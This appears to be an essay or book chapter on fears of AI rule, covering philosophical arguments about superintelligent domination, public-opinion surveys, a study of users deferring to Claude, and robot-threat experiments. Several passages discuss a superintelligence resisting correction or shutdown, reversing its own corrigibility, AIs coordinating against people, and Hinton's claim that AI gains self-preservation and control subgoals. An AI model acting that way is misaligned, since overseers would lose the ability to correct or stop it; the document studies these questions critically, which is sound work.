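Luck accepted that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but questioned whether this would be so bad. He compared building one to boarding a plane. People fly despite the small chance of a fatal crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay home without asking about the odds of a crash. Likewise, if the best result of building superintelligence is bad, nobody needs to calculate the risk of the worst one.

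He then repeated Sparrow's argument with God in place of the AI. He used the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good, because it would know the best thing to do and nothing irrational would stop it from doing it. Luck went through Sparrow's points in turn:

- God's goodness would not take away God's power to interfere.
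- God might consult people before acting, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed.
- God cannot want to do wrong, but people don't usually conclude that God is not an agent.
- Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

If Sparrow's argument works, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck expected this to trouble "pro-theists," people who want God to exist whether or not they believe he does. They have to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggested rejecting the claim that people should want to be completely free. He thought people should want "optimal" freedom, which means as much freedom as possible while still allowing someone to interfere when that is right.

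To support this, Luck imagined two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves. The people become decadent and decide to attack any alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it prevents the attack. Luck thought the second future was clearly better, even though people there are less free. He also cited the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because eliminating it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

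The story about the aliens supports a weaker conclusion than Luck's. Pettit defines basic liberties so that everyone can exercise them at once, so nobody has a basic liberty to exterminate their neighbors. A machine that could only prevent such attacks would not make people unfree in his sense. Luck could reply that a machine strong enough to stop all of humanity could do many other things to it. That is probably true, but then the story only shows that having a master can be useful. Sparrow can agree and still think the benefit doesn't justify having one.

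God and AI also differ in how they come to be good. Swinburne derives God's goodness from God's knowledge and freedom. Yudkowsky once expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to become good in much the same way, but later decided that this was a serious mistake. Engineers would have to make an AI good and then find a way to check that they had succeeded. People also don't choose whether God exists, so a believer could welcome God's rule and still object to a company building a ruler for everyone else. The comparison also won't persuade anyone who would rather not live under God.

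Luck wrote that he was not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and that developing one might be very bad for other reasons.

### Checks that people control

Sparrow's second step, which Luck did not dispute, can be challenged. If people could reliably stop a superintelligence, it would not dominate them, however clever it was. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines giving a superintelligence a limited public job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions could suspend, replace or dissolve it, and would have to renew its authority periodically. Rost also assumes the machine at least tries to do its job.

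He compares this arrangement with an independent central bank. Legislators can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders and eventually replace them. If the bank explains its decisions badly, the other checks still work. But all the checks require people who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that if nobody can do this for a superintelligence, the checks will fail together. People might have a legal right to switch it off but not be able to tell when they should, or to do it if it resisted.

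In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator, but for no more than six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost points out that a Roman dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else. He also lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

A superintelligence might accept correction because it wanted to, but making it want to would require solving the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, though nobody has shown how to do this for a machine that capable. If it were too weak to resist, it would not be the kind of machine Rost is discussing. He also allows that it might decide for itself to remain correctable, to keep people's trust. By Pettit's standard, that decision would not make people free, because the machine could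 later reverse it.

Even an obedient machine could end up running almost everything. If it did its first job better than any human institution, legislatures might reasonably give it a second, then a third. Each decision would be democratic, but together they would leave people with less and less to decide.

Rost suggests that any workable system would need several superintelligences to check one another. Republican political theorists have a theory about when a group dominates someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who could drive a professor out of a classroom if they all acted together. They don't normally dominate the professor, because no student can count on the others to join in. But a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the restroom is dominated, because any diner who objects can expect the other diners and the staff to help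 throw him out.

Superintelligences might coordinate so easily that they would be more like the diners than the students. Their rivalry would protect people only if at least one of them had a lasting reason to take people's side. They could also check one another's power while agreeing to ignore what people want.

Rost considers the objection that his conclusion follows from his definitions. If people must be able to understand and challenge their rulers, a ruler beyond human understanding is sure to fail. He answers that his tests give varied results for existing institutions, so he hasn't rigged them. That is fair, but the objection does limit Sparrow's conclusion. He assumes that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to restrain it, so his argument would not apply to a machine that people could reliably control.

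If a superintelligence could be reliably controlled, its owners could use it to interfere at will in everybody else's choices, and most people would then have human masters. Less powerful systems already raise a similar problem. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas uses Pettit's theory to argue that some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems. Some warehouses use software to assign work and cut the hours of employees who fall behind, and those employees typically have no way to challenge its decisions. Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, so on his view the master here would be the company rather than the software.

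### What freedom is worth

If no check works, people might still decide that a kind master is worth having. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so people can sensibly weigh a loss of freedom against other things. Someone with a fatal disease could reasonably accept a lot of domination in exchange for a cure. Many people already put up with a domineering boss because they need the money.

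But an employee can leave, at least in principle. The political theorist Frank Lovett once argued that people who can easily get another job just as good depend very little on their boss. Nobody living under a superintelligence could leave. The people who accepted the bargain would also be accepting it for their descendants, who might not want the same things. And as Luck notes, Pettit thinks justice and democracy depend on freedom, so people could lose those as well. These are reasons to insist on very large benefits in return, though they don't prove that the bargain could never be worth accepting.

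Sparrow's conclusion also depends on what would happen if people refused. Luck acknowledged that his comparison with the plane assumes the alternatives are no worse than boarding. If refusing means nobody builds a superintelligence, then freedom is a good reason to refuse. But if it means someone less careful builds an unfriendly one, people will lose their freedom anyway, and whether the machine is kind will matter enormously. Sparrow's argument is therefore a better reason to stop everyone from building superintelligence than to stop working on making it friendly.

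### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize after helping to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, also thinks that people will be unable to control a superintelligence, and he wants to build one that loves them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he criticized technology companies for trying to keep humans "dominant" and AI "submissive." He said this would not work because AI systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around it (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*).

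Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any smart AI to acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. Hinton said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts." He thought most AI mothers would choose to keep those instincts because they would not want people to die. This uses Bostrom's point about machines protecting their goals, but here that tendency would help people.

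Hinton told Zhao (2025) that he had held the idea for only a few months. In March 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) quoted him again: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies."

Nobody knows how to build such a mother. The magazine Entrepreneur reports that Hinton said he didn't know how to do it technically, but thought researchers should work on it. Companies also couldn't yet tell whether a model that acted in a caring way really cared. The baby's control over its mother doesn't help with this, because crying gets a mother out of bed only if she already cares about the baby.

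Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether there is an automatic maternal instinct to copy. Many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and attachment often develops over time. Hinton had acknowledged that mothers also face social pressure to look after their children. It's hard to see how people could put the same pressure on a superintelligence, which makes human motherhood a less useful model. But engineers might be able to build a machine that cares about people without reproducing human motherhood, so this objection weakens the analogy more than it weakens the case for building such a machine.

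Babies also grow up. A good mother prepares her child to live without her, and the child may eventually look after her. People would probably never catch up with a superintelligence unless they greatly enhanced their own minds, so they could stay dependent on it forever. Hinton had also warned that a superintelligence might control people as an adult controls a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets (TechCentral.ie, 2026). A loving mother may do this to get a toddler to bed, but Pettit counts manipulating an adult as interference.

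According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton also prefers a mother to an assistant as the model for AI, since people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother." Sparrow could quote the same line against him, because people who can't dismiss a machine depend on its will, even if it loves them as a mother would. In most countries, the law limits what a human mother can do to her child, but Hinton's AI mothers would have no such authority above them unless people found a check that worked.

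Harrison Dupré doubts that people must choose between dominating AI and becoming its babies. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Godfather of AI Says Obedience Won’t Save Us*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called for AI that protects human dignity and agency, while the technology executive Emmett Shear favored collaboration between people and AI. Li's proposal comes closer to answering Sparrow, because a well-treated pet lacks agency. But a superintelligence that protected people's agency only because it wanted to would still have the power to stop doing so.

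A machine that cared about freedom might recognize this and try to give up some of its power. When a master legally frees a slave, the law protects the freed person, who no longer has to rely on the master's kindness. A superintelligence could perhaps help people build a check on its power that it could not later undo. Until then, people would still depend on its goodwill, and they would need some way to tell whether the check was real.

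## What surveys and records of AI use show

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want humans to stay in control, although Wozniak said that people want to be the family pet. In late September 2026, a polling center run by The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 US adults what the government's priorities for AI should be. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

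Probably few people would call human control unimportant. Those who call it important might be thinking of a superintelligence that takes over, a self-driving car that won't brake, or a company that no regulator can restrain. The question also didn't specify which humans should have control, which matters a great deal to anyone who mainly fears the machines' owners.

### How many people are afraid

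In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent said they were concerned, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all.

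People can be somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do and still think it unlikely. Surveys with stricter wording find less fear. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, will cause the end of the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Wording probably explains a lot of the gap between 27 and 73 percent, but perhaps not all of it, because the polls reached different people at different times.

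In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, the economist Max Roser (2026) tried to get around the problem of wording by comparing five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. He included only surveys that recruited people at random, and left out panels that anyone can join because their results can be badly wrong. In one such panel, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, only 3 percent agreed. The surveys he chose are much better evidence than a show of hands at one of de Garis's talks.

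In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI. Pew, for instance, asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good."

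Pew has asked its question since 2021, with slightly different wording at first. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed within two points of that since, although AI systems have become far more capable. General unease about AI therefore doesn't seem to rise in step with its capabilities.

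Politics may explain more of the fear. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The figure has since risen to 61 percent among liberals, while among conservatives it is 44 percent. Both groups have seen the same improvements in AI, so those improvements alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

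### What the questions leave out

Quinnipiac's 73 percent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many people fear being ruled by AI. Someone who says they are very concerned about human survival might expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, or might be thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, an error in a nuclear warning system, or a collapse of society after most people lose their jobs. Someone who feared only being ruled could honestly answer that they were not concerned at all, because humanity could survive under an AI's rule.

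Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This suggests that fear of the people who make or use AI is at least as common as fear of AI itself. However, the 52 percent presumably includes people who were thinking of scammers rather than tyrants. It also includes some who fear both humans and AI agents, because people had to pick one answer.

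An older British survey separated the fears more carefully. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a nationally representative sample about four common hopes for AI and four common fears, each separately. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. People were most familiar with the ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, excited people more than they worried them.

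This design can distinguish people who fear losing their jobs to a machine from people who fear losing power to one. But "more powerful than humans" could describe an AI that rules people, one that kills them, or one that merely outranks them. Separating these meanings would take at least three more questions.

In a 2023 survey called AIMS by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 63 percent of US adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Some people may have supported both, much as Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop superintelligence but still care about artificial minds. Support for a ban is therefore poor evidence of the adversarial attitude. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. This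 is also poor evidence, because a voter could oppose it for fear of extinction, unemployment or billionaires.

Many people also don't have a settled opinion about AI. The survey researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. On some questions, a fifth of people or slightly more choose "not sure" when her team offers it as an answer. If a survey asked about "domination" in the republican sense, many people would probably answer "not sure" or guess at what the word meant.

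### Country, age and experience

Americans are unusually gloomy about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of 37 countries by Gallup and Microsoft. Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of them: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, said that Canada, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found a similar divide, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

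Fear of clever machines varies a lot from country to country, which would be odd if it were simply part of human nature. Cave's account fits the pattern better, since he blamed a European tradition that treats intelligence as a justification for ruling others. But several more ordinary explanations fit better too. People in rich countries may have more to lose from change, or may have read more articles about AI killing everyone. Diego-Rosell suggested that people who are already anxious about other things may carry that anxiety over to AI, which could help explain the results in Palestine. The survey measured emotions about AI in general, so it can't show whether anyone was worried about being ruled by it.

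People who use AI more tend to feel better about it, within the United States as well as across most of the countries that Gallup surveyed. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to affect the country positively over the next decade and 42 percent expected it to do so negatively. A breakdown by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) shows how much this varied with use and age:

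| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Don't use AI | 11% | 46% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% |
| Aged 18–29 | 9% | 53% |
| Aged 30–49 | 20% | 47% |
| Aged 50–64 | 16% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 21% | 32% |

Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. Diego-Rosell called this the biggest unanswered question in Gallup's data. Young adults' answers count against the idea that familiarity reduces fear. Gallup (2026) found that 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier, even though they had become more familiar with it. They may be worried about their first jobs rather than about being ruled by AI. Younger adults also seemed slightly more relaxed about the speed of AI progress. YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at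 about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults.

### Worrying about AI and using it anyway

Americans have adopted AI quickly but remain worried about it. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, while daily use rose from 14 to 21 percent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults used a chatbot every day and one in ten had used one for emotional support.

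If 62 percent of adults still used AI at least occasionally in September 2026, when 73 percent told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, then at least 35 percent were concerned and used it anyway (73 + 62 − 100). These totals don't show whether daily users were concerned, because there are few enough of them that nearly all could belong to the quarter of the public who were unconcerned. That is unlikely, though, because Annenberg found that a third of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country.

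People don't seem to act on the fear when they vote either. In the poll that Jain describes, just 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not put it in their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Some may believe that politicians can't prevent it, or expect it to happen long after the next election. Others may have said "likely" without much thought.

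People also tend to see AI as more dangerous to society than to themselves. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 percent of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 percent considered it that risky for themselves. This would help explain why someone who fears for humanity still asks a chatbot medical questions. Using chatbots despite that fear is also reasonable, because one person who stops would lose the benefits and have almost no effect on whether a company builds a superintelligence.

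When pollsters ask about particular decisions, people often accept a machine's help but want a human involved. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked people, for an earlier edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), who should read their medical scans if AI were more accurate than a human. 81 percent wanted both an AI and a human, 14 percent wanted only a human, and 3 percent wanted only the AI. The question didn't cover what should happen when the two disagree, which matters because a human who always agrees with the AI adds only formal approval.

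People also don't always resist AI most where it has the most power over them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans were more willing to accept AI in policing and facial recognition than in decisions about jobs, loans and health care. Someone mainly afraid of unchecked power might be expected to worry more about the police, who can use force, than about a bank, which can only refuse a loan. Perhaps respondents imagined that the police would use AI on criminals but that banks would use it on people like themselves.

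### Handing over judgment to Claude

Surveys can't show how much people let machines decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

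Three of the scales measured ways in which a conversation could weaken a person's hold on their own life:

- Claude might confirm a false belief, for example by agreeing that the government was plotting against the user.
- The user might hand over moral judgments, for example by asking Claude whether they were a good person.
- The user might hand over personal decisions, for example by asking what to text a partner and sending the answer word for word.

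Another scale measured how far users treated Claude as an authority, from using it as a tool, to telling it "you know better than me," to explicitly submitting to it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

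Users gave Claude authority voluntarily. When Claude gave moral verdicts, users had almost always asked for them, and they rarely argued with them. Some users called it "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Some of this was role-play, though it sounds like the servitude Butler warned about. Users who treated Claude as an authority most often gave it the role of an expert or mentor. The software also flagged some conversations in which the user made Claude call *them* "Master."

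In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions were rated favorably more often than average. The researchers thought this might reflect "a robust human desire to defer." But ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, regretted it at once, and told Claude, "It wasn't me."

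### How far to trust the ratings

The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with those of human raters, and more than 95 percent were within one level of the human's. This is a loose test because the scale has only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human unless the human said "severe."

Rare events are also easy to overcount. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 conversation in 2,000 is severe, and that the software catches every severe one but also wrongly flags 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000. Half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes, even though the software was right about 99.95 percent of all conversations. The software could also undercount, since the first step threw out about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating. Sharma and colleagues warn that their method doesn't give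 precise estimates.

The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so a person who asked Claude one question about a breakup looked the same as a person who had asked it about every decision for a year. They could not tell when a user followed bad advice and never mentioned it again. They found signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice in 0.018 percent of conversations, but believe the true figure is higher.

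These problems became more common in the sample of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. But people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and their reasons for rating may have changed. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, for example, users would have complained about them less, so personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

Asking Claude for direction is different from being ruled by it. Users can ignore advice they don't like, so by Pettit's standard Claude does not dominate them. Patients often defer to doctors, and the researchers say that deference need not be harmful. The people who told Claude they couldn't get through the day without it are a harder case, because they could no longer easily leave. Even then, Anthropic holds most of the power to interfere with them, because it can change the model or switch it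 off.

Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to gradual disempowerment, a slower way of losing control in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of the work that keeps an economy and a culture going. This can happen without any machine rebelling. If the researchers are right, someone who fears being ruled by AI but lets Claude make their relationship decisions is contributing slightly to that outcome. Asking Claude for dating advice has very little to do with the risk of a single superintelligence escaping its makers.

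### Do people who fear machine rule accept machine direction?

These sources don't show whether fear of machine rule affects how people use AI. The pollsters didn't see how people used AI, and Sharma and colleagues didn't know what Claude's users were afraid of. The users who called Claude "Master" may never have worried about superintelligence, and the people who worry most may use it only to fix code. A randomized trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that people readily followed personal advice from AI and were no better off for it in the long run. To help answer the question, such a trial would also have to compare people who fear machine rule with people who don't.

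Researchers could ask each person separate questions about their fears of being killed by AI, being ruled by it, losing rank to it, and the power of its owners. A few weeks later, they could give the same people a real decision, such as how to invest a small sum. Half would receive advice from an AI, and half would receive the same advice from what they believed was a human expert. Some of the advice would have to be bad, because following good advice is sensible. If people who feared machine rule resisted the AI but not the expert, the fear would be affecting what they did. If they resisted both, they might just dislike being told what to do.

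That experiment would still involve only advice that people could refuse. Warehouse workers whose hours depend on software are closer to being ruled, because refusing its instructions can cost them their pay. Employers' records could show how often these workers challenge the software, put up with it or quit. If the workers had also answered questions about their fears before taking the job, researchers could see whether those who had most feared machine rule were less likely to put up with it.

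## Experiments on what makes machines seem threatening

Surveys can measure how many people fear AI, but they can't show what caused the fear. To look for causes, psychologists have randomly assigned people to watch or read about different machines. If one group then feels more threatened than another, the machine is the likely reason, because only chance decided who was in each group.

### From rival groups to robots

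Much of this research borrows from intergroup threat theory, which psychologists developed to explain prejudice between human groups. In this theory, an outgroup ("them") can seem dangerous to an ingroup ("us") in two ways. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to the ingroup's safety, jobs or resources, while an identity threat is a perceived danger to what makes the ingroup distinct or special. A French worker perceives a realistic threat if he expects immigrants to take his job, and an identity threat if he expects them to change what it means to be French.

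An outgroup can alarm people by seeming very competent, and so better able to compete for jobs, or by becoming too similar to them, since people like their own group to be distinct. Both reactions depend on how people see the outgroup. For example, people may fear that immigrants will take their jobs even if this never happens. The theory can therefore help explain what causes a fear, but it can't show whether the fear is justified.

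In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues applied the theory to machines by adapting questionnaires that earlier researchers had written about ethnic and national groups. To measure realistic threat, they asked people whether robots were taking people's jobs and would endanger human safety in the long run. To measure identity threat, they asked whether advances in robotics were challenging the essence of being human.

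Identity threat resembles the humiliation that Turing expected people to feel if machines overtook them. Realistic threat combines the fear of death with the fear of unemployment. Neither is a good measure of the fear of being ruled, because a kind machine ruler could keep everyone safe and well fed and still be easy to tell apart from humans.

### The robot with a human face

Yogeeswaran and colleagues showed 311 American adults a four-minute documentary-style video in which robots cleaned, drove and looked after the elderly. It included a one-minute interview with one of two robots. Geminoid HI-2 is an android with hair, skin and clothes, built to look like its engineer. NAO has a head, arms and legs but is clearly a machine. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice.

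Half the viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at physical tasks such as weightlifting and tennis, and at mental tasks such as chess and problem-solving. The other half heard only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated how threatening robots in general were, from 1 to 7, and how much they supported robotics research, from 1 to 10. The averages were:

| Video | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
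|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| NAO, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| NAO, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Among people who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android felt more threatened, by 0.91 points for identity threat and 0.63 points for realistic threat. These gaps equal about 0.6 standard deviations for identity threat (0.91 ÷ 1.54) and about 0.5 for realistic threat (0.63 ÷ 1.25). The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers in these two groups spread around the average.

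If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the android would report more identity threat than a randomly chosen viewer of NAO about 66 percent of the time, and more realistic threat about 64 percent of the time. Both figures would be 50 percent if there were no difference between the robots. These effects are moderate, and quite large for a change to a single minute of video.

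People felt more threatened only when the robot both looked human and was said to outperform humans. Neither factor had an effect alone, which surprised the researchers, who had expected superior ability to matter by itself. Among people who saw the NAO robot, those told that robots outperform humans felt slightly less threatened than those who weren't, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

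The results for research funding were similar but weaker. People who heard that robots outperform humans supported research less after seeing the android than after seeing NAO. Those who felt more threatened also tended to support research less. This link was stronger for worries about jobs and safety, or realistic threat (a correlation of −0.45), than for worries about human uniqueness, or identity threat (−0.30), although the android did more to raise identity threat.

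To explain why a face would matter so much, Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from films such as *The Terminator* to fear capable androids, or may assume that a robot like NAO is under human control. They didn't test either explanation. Another possibility is that viewers didn't believe NAO could beat anyone at tennis. In a pilot study, 85 people thought the two robots were about equally able to play sports and solve puzzles, but the researchers didn't ask them whether either robot could do so better than a human.

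The Geminoid made people more afraid of robots than NAO did only when it was said to outperform humans. It was equally creepy without that claim, so the difference is hard to explain by the more familiar "uncanny valley," the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 proposal that people recoil from things that look almost but not quite human.

### Too much like us

In *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten found, by contrast, that a human appearance could make robots seem more threatening even when participants read nothing about the robots' abilities. In their first study, 182 people in Italy each saw photographs of one robot. The robot was either plainly mechanical (a snake-like one, for example), human in shape but with visible machinery, or an android.

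The participants then rated four statements about the robot from 1, strongly disagree, to 7, strongly agree:

- It seems to lessen the value of human existence.
- It could damage relations between people.
- Someone could easily use it for evil.
- It will soon control humans.

The average across these statements was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for robots with a human shape and 3.23 for androids. In a second study, 51 psychology students rated all three kinds, and the averages were 2.78, 3.08 and 4.16. Since 4 means "neither agree nor disagree," people on average disagreed with the alarming statements in every case except androids in the second study, where they were close to neutral. The androids made people less sure that robots were harmless, but did not convince them that robots were about to take over.

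The fourth statement comes close to the fear of being ruled, and the third to the fear of people who control the machines. Ferrari and colleagues averaged all four answers, but report that each showed a similar pattern. A more humanlike appearance therefore seems to increase several fears, including some that have nothing to do with looks. For example, a person could use a snake-like robot for evil just as well as a humanlike one.

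Androids alarmed people in the Italian experiment, but in the American one they did so only when viewers also heard that robots outperform humans. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. The Italians saw a greater contrast between the robots. On a 7-point scale of how human the robot looked, they gave androids 4.91 and human-shaped robots 2.15, while the gap between the Geminoid and NAO in the American pilot study was only about one point. Ferrari and colleagues also asked about the robot in the photographs, while the Americans answered questions about robots in general.

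Ferrari and colleagues believe androids cause alarm because they blur the boundary between humans and machines. They compare an android to an impostor, who threatens a group by passing as a member. In the second study, the more students thought a robot blurred the boundary, the more damage they thought it could do, and this partly accounted for the difference between the kinds of robot. But the students answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so a general dislike of androids could have raised both ratings. All but two of the students were women, and in the first study women were more worried than men, so their answers may not be typical.

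The Italian results also bear on Pinker's view that people who fear AI project a human desire to dominate onto it. If he is right, the most human-looking robots should seem most dangerous, and they did. His view also suggests that people fear androids because they imagine human motives in them. In the first study, people did attribute slightly more feelings and human traits to androids, but this didn't explain why they found androids more threatening.

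That is only weak evidence against projection. The researchers averaged twenty human traits into one score, and these included "friendly," "childish" and "sympathetic" as well as "aggressive" and "ambitious." Someone who thought an android was ambitious and unfriendly could get the same score as someone who thought it was friendly and unambitious. A fairer test of Pinker's idea would look only at ambition and aggression.

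### Machines that disobey

A human appearance is a poor guide to danger. Safety researchers have more reason to worry about a machine that can ignore its orders, because people may be unable to stop it. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested how people respond to such machines by showing Americans a video of robots at work. Some participants learned that the robots could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow them.

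People who saw the disobedient robots perceived more realistic threat and more identity threat from robots in general. They also felt more negative about robots and more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain these reactions, but realistic threat often mattered more. People seem to have been responding to the robots' disobedience, which really would make a powerful machine harder to control.

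Participants may also have been responding to the familiar story of robots rebelling. A robot that disregards a command might be rebelling, or it might be like Yudkowsky's traffic controller, which runs people over because nobody taught it not to. If participants pictured a rebellion, they recognized a real danger but imagined the wrong cause. The experiment doesn't show which they pictured, because they rated how threatening the robots were, not why the robots might disobey.

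Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) looked at a milder kind of independence in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Across four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about an invented "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. In one version, Corion couldn't turn itself on and stayed off until somebody wanted another calculation. In the autonomous version, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing math.

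The descriptions greatly changed how people saw Corion but barely changed their view of AI as a whole. In the first experiment, people rated Corion's autonomy at about 12 out of 100 after reading the first version and about 75 after reading the second. Those who read about the autonomous Corion also thought AI in general was more likely to harm people, but only by 0.28 standard deviations. The effects in the two later experiments that varied autonomy were about 0.24 and 0.11, calculated from their test statistics.

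Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, it raised perceived harm by only about 0.11 standard deviations. People who thought AI was harmful tended to favor bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 across the experiments. But even if the whole correlation of 0.58 came from perceived harm causing support for bans, autonomy would have raised that support by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.10.

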